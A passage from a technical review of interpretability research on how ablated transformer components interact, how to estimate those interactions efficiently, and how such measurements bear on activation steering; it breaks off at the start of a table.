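Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they estimated every component's effect in each of 1,000 examples and defined the circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

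Necessity and the specificity gap were both calculated from accuracy on 200 other examples. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives averages for EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to estimate component effects without patching every component separately.

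| Units | Method | Necessity, zero ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The circuits in the first row pass the usual test of necessity, but ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy on a task about as much as ablating the task's own. The choice of replacement value doesn't explain this, because across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers and at least 0.80 for neuron circuits.

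The circuits in the first row also overlap heavily. On average, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components. This is partly due to the choice of units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, so the top 10% is about 24 components, and nearly all of these were MLP layers. Because the model has only 26 MLP layers, circuits that each contain most of them must overlap, and ablating that many would probably damage performance on any task.

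Li and Subramani therefore also ablated the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits separately, using a stricter definition that required a component to appear in every example's list. Ablating the shared part reduced accuracy the most on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is only half of a double dissociation, because ablating the unshared parts of the other circuits hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

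Neuron circuits are more selective but still not fully separate. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating other tasks' circuits still removed an average of 26% to 31%. Neuron circuits also vary between examples. The neurons in a task's circuit made up about 4% of a typical example's list, compared with 89% for heads and MLP layers under EAP-IG.

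In indirect-object identification, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across examples in Gemma 2 2B, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. Treating the recurring features as the circuit and measuring their interaction with another circuit would therefore miss the features that pick out the name.

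### Circuits for closely related tasks

Overlap is easier to interpret when the relationship between the tasks is known. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string or reversing it. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of individual activations that could reproduce the model's output while all the others stayed at their average values. They then tested each circuit on the other operations. The table shows the accuracy for four of them:

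| Circuit | Copy | Repeat twice | Reverse | Move first symbol to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Repeat twice | 90% | 86% | 12% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Move first symbol to end | 16% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The circuit for repeating a string can also copy one, which makes sense because repetition includes copying. But the circuit for copying can't repeat a string, even though a model could in principle do this by copying the string twice.

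The last two circuits each do their own task and fail completely at the other's. This test measures what each circuit can do alone, not what the model loses when the circuit is removed, so it does not establish a double dissociation. Two circuits could share most of their components and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one component that the other task requires. Ablating either circuit might then break both tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also kept the averages from a circuit's original task as replacement values when they tested it on a new one, which may have lowered its scores there.

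Combining circuits with set operations also produced subnetworks that could do tasks beyond those of the original circuits. If the union of two circuits performs a task that neither can perform alone, their contributions to accuracy on that task are not additive. Circuits for separate operations can therefore still interact on a task that needs both operations.

### Groups of heads that copy repeated text

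Outside the indirect-object circuit, the best evidence about additivity on a single task comes from induction, the copying of repeated sequences. Newer results on induction don't fit Mueller's 2024 observation that components pushing the output in the same direction often have additive effects, though that observation was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the indirect-object study) grouped the heads of GPT-2 small using only the model's weights. The method measures how closely the directions that one head writes to the residual stream match the directions that a later head reads. Heads with unusually strong matches formed five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads, and also head 4.11, which attends to the previous token.

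To test this community, Wang used prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The output measure was the induction gain, which is the model's average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the copy. It was 12.40 nats in the intact model. Mean ablation destroyed these shares of it:

| Ablated heads | Number | Share of gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
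| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads from the same layers destroyed a median of 1.9%. Wang concludes that the community does more than the sum of its parts and attributes this to redundancy. That holds if the community is divided into three parts, whose effects add up to 76.2%. But the interactions between pairs of groups have opposite signs:

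- **Head 4.11 and the other 24 heads:** 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 percentage points
- **The induction heads and the remaining 25:** 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 percentage points

The positive value is consistent with a backup arrangement. Ablating head 4.11 removes 1.9% of the gain in the intact model, but a further 59.4% after the other 24 heads are ablated. Some of those heads can probably supply the same information about previous tokens, although the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

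Effects that add in log-odds can look superadditive when measured in loss. Converting the average losses to log-odds and adding the separate effects predicts a loss of about 2.7 nats on the copied block, but the measured loss was 9.06. This check is rough because it treats an average over many tokens as a single prediction, but the change of scale seems to explain little of the interaction.

The negative interaction, −39.0, is harder to interpret. Like accuracy, the induction gain has a floor, so ablating both groups can remove only about 100% of it. Ablating them separately removes 60.8% and 72.9%, which add up to 133.7%, so the interaction must be about −33.7 or lower. This limit accounts for most of the −39.0. Induction heads also rely on previous-token heads, and that dependence would make the interaction negative too.

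Wang repeated the experiment on other models. The next table separates each community's induction heads from the rest of the community. It omits GPT-Neo, where ablating random heads removed up to 97.1% of the gain.

| Model | Induction heads in community | Their effect | Effect of the rest | Joint effect | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
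| GPT-2 medium | 5 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 4 | 1.0% | 102.0% | 108.5% | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 18.5% | 92.1% | 86.2% | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | 35.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | −35.5 |

In the last three models, ablating the rest of the community already destroys nearly all of the gain, so the joint ablation can show little additional effect. The community in Pythia-2.8B also contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, far more than a typical circuit. GPT-2 medium is more informative because ablating its five induction heads has an effect of only 4.7% in the intact model, but 18.0% when the other 42 heads in the community are already ablated.

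### Two rows of weights in a DNA model

The two DNABERT-2 weight rows described earlier interact much more strongly relative to their separate effects. Their interaction is 2.01, while their separate effects are 0.0218 and 0.0064. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of removing them, the interaction fell to 0.0528. If it were proportional to the product of the amounts removed, it would have fallen only to a quarter of its original size, or about 0.50. The interaction therefore occurs mostly when the rows are almost completely removed.

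Interactions still mattered for predicting the damage when Tzanakakis and colleagues halved various combinations of ten rows. Adding up the measured single-row effects gave an R² of −0.02, slightly worse than always guessing the average. An additive model with a fitted effect for each row reached 0.52, and adding pair terms raised this to 0.89. The same two rows had the largest of the 45 pair terms at both strengths, although the fitting procedure did not favour them.

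The 2.01 is based on changes in loss, so a very confident model could produce it without any interaction in its logits. Suppose the model were choosing between two answers and the right one led by 10.8 logits. If two ablations lowered this lead by about 7.0 and 5.7, and their effects added exactly in logits, they would raise the loss by roughly 0.022 and 0.006 separately but by 2.0 together. Such confidence would be surprising in a model that predicts hidden stretches of DNA, but only a measurement in logits could rule out this explanation.

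### Features in a single-cell model

The result that seems to conflict most with these comes from *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The experiment used eight groups of three sparse-autoencoder features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups, all three features were linked to the same biological process, such as cell division.

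Kendiukhov ablated every combination of the three features in 200 cells and measured how much the features in layer 17 changed. Of 5,000 cases with a significant effect, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% were additive and 0.14% were superadditive. In the seven same-process groups, the joint effect averaged 59% of the sum of the separate effects.

These percentages are based on changes in feature activation rather than performance, so they are not comparable with the results for induction or DNABERT-2. The score was Cohen's d, the average change in a feature's activation divided by its standard deviation. Because the classification ignored the sign of d, opposite effects that add exactly look subadditive, as with KL divergence, but exactly additive effects never look superadditive.

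The lack of superadditive cases also doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model has no logic requiring several features at once. AND gates require several features at once, and they are subadditive, as are serial chains.

Kendiukhov also argues that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated, because the joint effect falls from 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs to 59% for triplets. But pairwise overlap alone would cause a fall. If every pair's joint effect were 74% of its sum and there were no third-order interaction, the triplet's joint effect would be 2 × 74% − 100% = 48% of its sum. The observed 59% is higher, so on these averages the third-order term offsets some of the pairwise overlap.

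### Which circuit an interaction refers to

All of these measurements assume that the researcher has identified the right set of components. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a search can return many different sets for the same behaviour. They used ACDC, the edge-removal program described earlier, to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The prompts contained tokens from one of four frequency ranges, or a mixture of all four. Three runs for each model and type of prompt produced 75 circuits.

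The circuits for rare and common tokens were largely interchangeable, though many of their edges differed. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency ranges had on average 37% of their combined edges in common. Two runs on the same range shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from variation between runs of the search. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Edges found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own.

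To check whether their tests were too weak to detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used different components for two rules. Their method detected the difference. They also describe a study by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions. That study found multiple circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit.

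The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

If several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, there may be no single value for "the" interaction between that behaviour's circuit and another component. Suppose either of two paths, P and Q, can produce the right answer, and P depends on a component R while Q does not. A search for a minimal circuit could return P together with R, or Q alone. The ablation effects are:

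| First set | Second set | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | R | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Both rows are correct, but they describe different sets of components. An interaction is therefore a property of the sets the researcher ablated, and it applies to a behaviour only if other valid circuits give a similar result. Researchers can check this by repeating the circuit search, measuring the interaction for each version and reporting the range. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which would give a more stable set to ablate but could leave out a real backup path if different runs keep different paths.

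### How common interaction is

Interactions are probably common among components that serve the same behaviour. They appear in the copying heads of GPT-2, the weight rows of DNABERT-2 and the indirect-object circuit. The evidence from Greater-Than, the task of completing a range of years, is indirect. The noising and denoising rankings that Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared on this task differ widely, which suggests that many heads' effects depend on the rest of the model. This doesn't show which components interact or whether their joint effects are larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

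These studies can't establish what share of all pairs interact, because the researchers chose components likely to be interesting. Tzanakakis and colleagues selected rows with extreme activations and describe their multi-row results as existence proofs from single models. Wang ablated the one community whose function was already known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and found that heads outside the circuit had a median interaction of about zero with the rest of the model. A random pair of heads may therefore have little interaction on a given task, though the DNABERT-2 results show that small separate effects don't guarantee a small interaction.

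There is much less evidence for large models. The largest model in these joint ablations was Pythia-2.8B, where the size of the community makes the result hard to interpret. GPT-2 medium and large lose much less of their copying ability than GPT-2 small when their top five induction heads are ablated, which could mean that larger models have more backups. But the same ablation removed 41.3% of the gain in Pythia-2.8B, so there is no consistent trend with size. For circuits that contribute to the same task, measuring the interaction is safer than assuming it is zero.

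## Estimating interactions without testing every pair

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Testing them all on one prompt takes 10,441 runs: one with no ablation, 144 with one head ablated and 10,296 with two. This is feasible in a model this small, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), testing one ablation of this model on 120 multiple-choice questions took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, testing every pair would take about ten days.

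Measuring interactions among three or more heads takes many more runs than testing every pair. GPT-2 small's heads form 487,344 groups of three, and each extra head doubles the number of possible subsets, which reaches about 2 × 10⁴³ for 144 heads. Researchers can avoid most of these runs by making some assumptions about the interactions. They can test groups of components, fit a model to the results of random ablations, estimate curvature from gradients, or average over sampled contexts.

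### Testing groups first

The simplest way to run fewer tests is to group components by role and treat each group as one component. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form 325 pairs, but their seven roles form 21. Testing all pairs of roles takes 29 runs, compared with 352 for all pairs of heads. Erramilli likewise measured three interactions between groups of late heads instead of testing 46 pairs of individual heads. Conditional co-ablation, a related method, tests each remaining head against one group.

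A group test measures only the total interaction, so positive and negative interactions within a group can cancel. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads interact negatively with the induction heads and positively with the negative name movers. A researcher who put the induction heads and negative name movers in one group would underestimate how strongly both depend on S-inhibition. Grouping heads by role avoids this mistake, but the researcher must already know the roles.

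### Fitting a model to random ablations

When the roles are unknown, a researcher can ablate many random subsets and work out the individual effects from the results. Each run gives one equation. If heads 2 and 5 are ablated, for example, the damage is the sum of head 2's effect, head 5's effect and their interaction. Solving for every unknown normally takes at least as many equations as unknowns. But if only k of the N unknowns are much different from zero, compressed sensing can estimate them with a number of runs roughly proportional to k × log(N/k).

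Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used compressed sensing to find attention heads that matter for particular skills. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, they zeroed about 2% of the heads at a time, ablating each head about equally often. They measured accuracy on 100 problems for each subset, then fitted a lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. With 100 subsets, ablating the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K mathematics benchmark by an average of 40.6 points, but lowered scores on general benchmarks by only 1.0. A greedy search, which repeatedly ablates the most damaging remaining head, took 5,120 evaluations and found five heads whose ablation lowered accuracy by 55.4 points.

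The method is less reliable for ranking heads. With 100 subsets, it found on average half of the two heads that ranked highest in single ablations and a third of the top five. With 300 subsets, it found 67% of the top two and 53% of the top five. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the damage, so the order of the others means little.

The additive model treats interactions as noise, and the same data contain too few joint removals to estimate most of them. If each head is removed in 2% of runs, a given pair is removed together in about 0.04%, so most pairs are never removed together in 100 runs. Estimating pair interactions requires removing more heads at once, which can damage the network so badly that individual effects disappear.

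*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimates interactions using a Fourier transform, which rewrites the score as a sum of terms, one for each subset of components. Each term is a fixed coefficient whose sign flips when an odd number of the subset's components are missing. Multiplying a pair's coefficient by −4 gives I(A,B) averaged over every possible state of the other components. In the earlier example with scores of 4.0, 3.5, 3.6 and 1.0, the coefficient is (4.0 − 3.5 − 3.6 + 1.0)/4 = −0.525, and −4 × −0.525 = 2.1, which matches the interaction calculated directly.

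SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. Choose ablation patterns that add the coefficients together in a few hundred bins. If few coefficients are large, many of them will be alone in a bin.
2. Repeat the patterns with selected components switched between intact and ablated. A coefficient's sign changes according to which components belong to it, so the sequence of signs identifies its members. An error-correcting code, of the kind used in digital communication, allows for noise.
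3. Subtract the coefficients already found from their bins, which may leave others alone, and repeat.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by masking parts of the input, such as words, rather than by ablating heads. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 components. Testing every pair would take only 5,051, so SPEX is not worth using for pairs alone. But it also searches for interactions among up to five components, and testing every subset up to that size would take about 79 million runs.

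Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It relies on their finding that large interactions usually come with large lower-order ones. On two tasks, when they removed one member from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the results of random ablations, because these trees build complicated rules one component at a time and so learn such hierarchies well. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.

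Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to three groups of three layers in Llama 3.1 8B, with 96 attention heads in each group. They measured accuracy on history questions for 5,000 random subsets of heads per group, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. Using the fitted model to choose which heads to keep gave higher accuracy on new questions than using a lasso or the best of 5,000 random subsets. This is good evidence that the interactions are useful for choosing heads. Interactions within a layer made up a larger share of the fitted response in the later layers.

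The experiment used 5,000 runs, more than the 4,657 needed to test every pair of the 96 heads, but it covered higher-order interactions and each estimate drew on all the runs. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the surviving heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones. This can create interactions between heads in the same layer, because removing one changes what the others contribute. They applied the same scaling at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers.

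An additive model may be enough for finding important heads. Bair and colleagues compared their additive method with ProxySPEX on mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads, and ablating the five it chose lowered accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations to search 96 heads in the middle layers, and ablating its five lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. Those 500 evaluations were a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues had used. The comparison also doesn't test how well either method predicts joint ablations.

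ProxySPEX does worse when interactions have no lower-order parts. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made only of ten five-way terms.

### Measuring curvature with gradients

Researchers who can calculate gradients have a cheaper option. Let m be the strength of a component's ablation, from 0 (intact) to 1 (fully ablated). If the score is a quadratic function of these strengths, then:

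I(A,B) = −(second derivative of the score with respect to m for A and m for B)

Suppose the score is A's output times B's, both outputs are 2, and ablation sets them to zero. The score is then 4 × (1 − m for A) × (1 − m for B). Its mixed second derivative is 4, so the interaction is −4, as in the four-run calculation.

A Hessian-vector product gives these second derivatives without constructing the full Hessian. It measures how the gradient changes as the ablation strengths change in a chosen direction. If only A's strength changes, one product gives A's second derivative with every other component, so 144 products would cover all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Each product takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient.

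Attribution patching uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every patch, assuming that the score changes linearly. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) used Hessian-vector products to correct for curvature and improve estimates for single components. They calculated the correction either once or at five points between the original activation and its replacement. The table shows the average error for the five most important components on the indirect-object task, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

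| Model | Gradient alone | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the curvature at the starting point was a poor estimate of the curvature along the rest of the path, and one correction doubled the error. Zhang and Wang also found that a neuron's own activation function is almost useless for estimating the relevant curvature. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04, so the correction has to include the later layers.

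Patching several components together adds cross terms, which are the interactions between them. Zhang and Wang did not measure these terms, and they estimate that doing so would take a number of queries that grows with the square of the number of components. But one query returns a component's cross terms with all the others, so the number of queries only needs to grow linearly with the number of components.

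The main weakness for interactions is that curvature in the intact model may not describe full ablation. In the first section's example of two heads feeding one neuron, the interaction is −1, but the neuron responds linearly near the intact state, so a Hessian-vector product there gives 0. The same problem arises with real activation functions, although they are smoother. The two DNABERT-2 rows interacted mostly when they were almost fully ablated, so curvature in the intact model would probably underestimate their interaction. Averaging the curvature over several ablation strengths reduces this error but takes more queries.

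The estimate also depends on which variable the researcher changes. If a researcher adds a fixed change to each component's output, a purely linear chain from A to B has no curvature, even though its ablation interaction is −1. Varying ablation strengths instead avoids this problem, because fully ablating B also blocks any change coming from A. None of these methods works directly on scores that have no useful gradient, such as accuracy.

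### Averaging over many contexts

Another approach is to measure a component's effect in many partly ablated versions of the model and average the results. The standard average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. To estimate it, a researcher ablates the components one by one in a random order, records the damage from each, and repeats this with other orders.

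Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this to image classifiers in *Neuron Shapley*. They stopped each sequence once the model had almost no accuracy left, and used most of their samples on the filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) near the cutoff for the top 100. In one network, this reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the 10 with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

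A component's Shapley value includes the effects of its interactions but doesn't show them separately. In a two-component OR or AND gate, each component has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the interaction is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices keep the sign by averaging the four-run interaction over sets of other missing components. The Banzhaf index gives every set equal weight, while the Shapley index gives each set size equal total weight.

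Calculating either index exactly takes a run for every subset, which is 4,096 runs for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* reduces the work by ignoring terms with three or more heads and splitting each pair term equally between its members. In the earlier three-component example, this shortcut would give component A a value of 0.5 + 2.1/2 = 1.55. The exact value is 1.82 because it also includes a third of the three-way term.

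*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates interactions without dropping the higher orders. It fits a simpler model, such as a set of decision trees, calculates that model's interactions, and adds a correction estimated from the model's errors. If the simpler model fits badly, the estimate depends more on the correction.

Averages over contexts may also measure the wrong quantity. In the three-component example, A and B have an interaction of 2.1 in the intact model and 2.9 when C is missing, so both indices give 2.5, which is correct for neither state. With 144 heads, nearly all the contexts in a Banzhaf average are models with about half their heads missing. Aghilar and colleagues showed that pair indices give either zero or a misleading value for three-way parity.

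### A test with known interactions

These estimates are hard to check in a language model because nobody knows all the true interactions. Erramilli therefore built an artificial response with 64 components. Only four of its 2,080 possible terms (64 single effects and 2,016 pair interactions) were nonzero. Two were single effects, one was an interaction between components with no effects of their own, and one was an interaction that imitated redundancy.

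Erramilli first took 256 measurements, each changing several components, so that too little data would not explain any failure. Additive models still explained less than half of the variance in new measurements. Given a candidate term for every pair of components, orthogonal matching pursuit predicted the new measurements almost perfectly. This procedure picks the term that best explains the remaining error, refits all the terms chosen so far, and repeats.

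Erramilli then looked for the smallest number of measurements that explained at least 95% of the variance and found at least 99% of the true pairs:

| Method | Weaker intervention | Stronger intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Test every pair | 2,016 | 2,016 |
| Subset measurements with pair terms | 64 | 72 |
| Hessian-vector queries, plus one backward pass | 12 | 24 |

The gradient method needed fewer queries than there were components because each query mixed several components, and the same assumption of few interactions let the method separate them. The artificial response was also exactly quadratic, which gave the method an advantage it wouldn't have on real networks.

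Predicting the response required knowing the single effects and the size of each interaction, as well as which pairs interact. Without the backward pass, Erramilli's Hessian-vector queries identified the correct pairs but explained only 36% of the variance for the weaker intervention and 60% for the stronger one, because the single effects were missing. With 96 subset measurements and the weaker intervention, the method still found the right pairs at five times the highest noise level that allowed accurate prediction. A list of interacting pairs may therefore be reliable even when the estimated sizes of the interactions are not.

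A good fit to the original measurements can also be misleading. If a researcher always ablates A and B together and the damage is 3 each time, the data fit equally well whether A alone causes the damage, B alone causes it, or neither has an effect alone and their interaction is 3. Repeating the same ablation would not distinguish these explanations, but ablating B alone would rule out at least one. Erramilli created this problem deliberately by giving an irrelevant component the same pattern of changes as a real one. Choosing the terms on one set of subsets and checking them on independently drawn subsets removed the false result. Erramilli did not test the harder case in which a false pair has the same pattern as a true pair.

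### When the assumptions fail

The savings in the artificial test depend on interactions being rare. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 10,440 single and pair terms in total. The formula k × log(N/k) gives about 31 measurements if four of these terms matter and about 1,070 if 300 do. The artificial test needed nearly three times as many measurements as the formula gives. At that rate, the method would need over a hundred times fewer measurements than testing every pair in the first case, but only three to four times fewer in the second. A circuit whose heads nearly all serve one task may be closer to the second case. All 36 measured pairs of S-inhibition and upstream heads had nonzero interactions.

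Methods that model only pairwise interactions also assume that higher-order interactions are negligible. When a three-way interaction exists, a pairwise model attributes part of it to the pairs, and each pair's share depends on which subsets the researcher tested. Such a model can predict the effects of ablating subsets similar to the tested ones but still fail when a whole circuit is ablated.

The choice of units can make both assumptions false. Suppose two heads have an interaction of 1, and a researcher divides each head into 64 coordinates that contribute equally. The interaction becomes 4,096 interactions of about 0.0002 each, and a method that searches for a few large terms will probably find none of them.

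### When an additive model is enough

An additive model may fail on new ablations because its predictions are wrongly scaled rather than because circuits interact, so it does not always need pair terms. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, Erramilli found that a gradient-based additive model explained 82% of the variance in the effects of strong interventions. Multiplying all its predictions by one constant raised this to 96%, and eight test interventions were enough to estimate the constant fairly well.

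If the error remains, pair terms are worth trying, as they were for the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. They made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-7B. Erramilli changed the model's activations along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and measured how much more likely it became to refuse a request. The additive model explained 98.29% of the variance on new combinations of changes, and adding all 28 pair terms raised this to 98.35%. The average error became 0.3% larger, with a 95% interval from 3.6% larger to 5.7% smaller. Erramilli had decided in advance that a 5% reduction would be worthwhile, and the interval doesn't quite exclude a reduction that large. The result justifies stopping at the additive model for these interventions, but it doesn't show that the eight directions act independently.

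## Using interaction measurements to guide steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, without retraining. People often want several changes at once, such as making a chatbot answer in German and keep its answers short. Planning these changes from their separate effects assumes that their combined effect is the sum of the separate ones. An interaction map (a table of the measured interactions among a set of components) could show where this assumption fails. However, researchers have mostly measured interactions by removing components, whereas steering usually adds something to the activations.

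### How steering works

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone or frequent rhetorical questions. A model first answers a set of questions in the style, then answers them while avoiding it. The researchers average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract:

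v = average activation with the style − average activation without it

While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector to the stream h at every token:

steered h = h + αv

The layer and the steering strength α are tuned for each style, because steering has little effect when α is too small and makes the text incoherent when α is too large.

Patching can also serve as a targeted edit. Replacing an activation m with a donor activation m′ is the same as adding m′ − m, so a patch is a steering vector made for one pair of prompts. It inserts a value that the component produces on some prompt, but it needs a suitable donor. The Louvre patch described earlier can push an answer towards "Paris" but not towards "Berlin". A steering vector averaged over many such differences can be used on any prompt, though it may not fit any of them exactly.

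### What an interaction map could tell a steerer

Suppose a researcher wants to stop GPT-2 small from giving the right name in indirect-object sentences. Erramilli measured a positive interaction between the name movers and their backups, so the researcher should expect the backups to offset much of the damage from suppressing the name movers alone. Ablating both groups does about four times as much damage as ablating only the name movers. But the sign of the interaction isn't enough to choose the second target. The name movers also have a positive interaction with the negative name movers, and suppressing those would raise the logit difference, so the map has to list each group's separate effect too.

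A negative interaction can indicate that an edit works only while another component is active. For example, nearly half of the effect of induction head 5.5 depends on S-inhibition head 8.6. A researcher who strengthened the signal from 5.5 while suppressing 8.6 for another reason might therefore get only about half the expected benefit.

When the interaction between two components is near zero, edits to them are probably safe to combine. Backup head 9.7 has almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so a researcher could plan edits to the two separately. This holds only for the measured task and while the rest of the model is intact, since a third edit could make the two interact.

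Predicting side effects requires a second map with a different output score. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference on indirect-object sentences, but removing it could cause mistakes elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues found that this head helps prevent mistakes in other text, such as predicting a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". A map made only from indirect-object sentences would not show this.

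### Why ablation may not predict steering

All of these examples assume that a component's behaviour under ablation carries over to other edits. To see when it does, let f(h) be the output score as a function of the residual stream at one layer, and let u and v be two steering vectors. Their interaction is:

S(u,v) = f(h+u+v) − f(h+u) − f(h+v) + f(h)

A positive S means that the vectors raise the score by more together than the sum of their separate effects. Regrouping the terms gives the change in v's effect when u is also present:

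S(u,v) = [f(h+u+v) − f(h+u)] − [f(h+v) − f(h)]

As with the interaction inside a single patch, the difference between the brackets is a change in slope, here caused by u. If f is smooth, adding this change up over both movements gives:

S(u,v) = uᵀ H̄ v

H̄ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram with corners h, h+u, h+v and h+u+v. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives an equivalent double integral for ablations in two different layers.

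Suppose that a and b are the outputs of two heads in the same layer, and that ablation sets them to zero. The corners are then h, h−a, h−b and h−a−b, and the ablation interaction I equals −S(−a,−b). If a researcher steers by adding more of a and b, the steering and ablation parallelograms lie on opposite sides of h and touch only at h. This doesn't matter for small changes, because the curvature near h determines both interactions. But if the changes are large, even the sign of the steering interaction predicted from ablation can be wrong.

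The neuron from the first section, with a ceiling added, shows how. It outputs 0 until its input passes 1, then outputs the excess, and its output stops rising at 2. Two heads each contribute 1 to its input.

| Edit | Output with neither edit | With one | With both | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each head's contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Double each head's contribution | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

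Removing the contributions takes the neuron below its threshold, and doubling them takes it up to its ceiling. Attention weights also level off, near 0 and near 1, so this kind of reversal is plausible in real models. Many steering vectors also don't match the output of any one component, and an ablation map gives no direct information about those vectors.

There is some direct evidence that patching and ablation give different results for the same circuit. Khemais searched the 336 heads and 28 MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for circuits that handle five pairs of indirect-object prompts. The goal was to find up to six components whose clean activations would restore the clean answer in a corrupted run. Khemais then set the same components to zero and measured the effect on the clean prompt.

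| Names in the prompts | Recovery from patching | Gap between patching and ablation effects | Difference between the two prompts' scores left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
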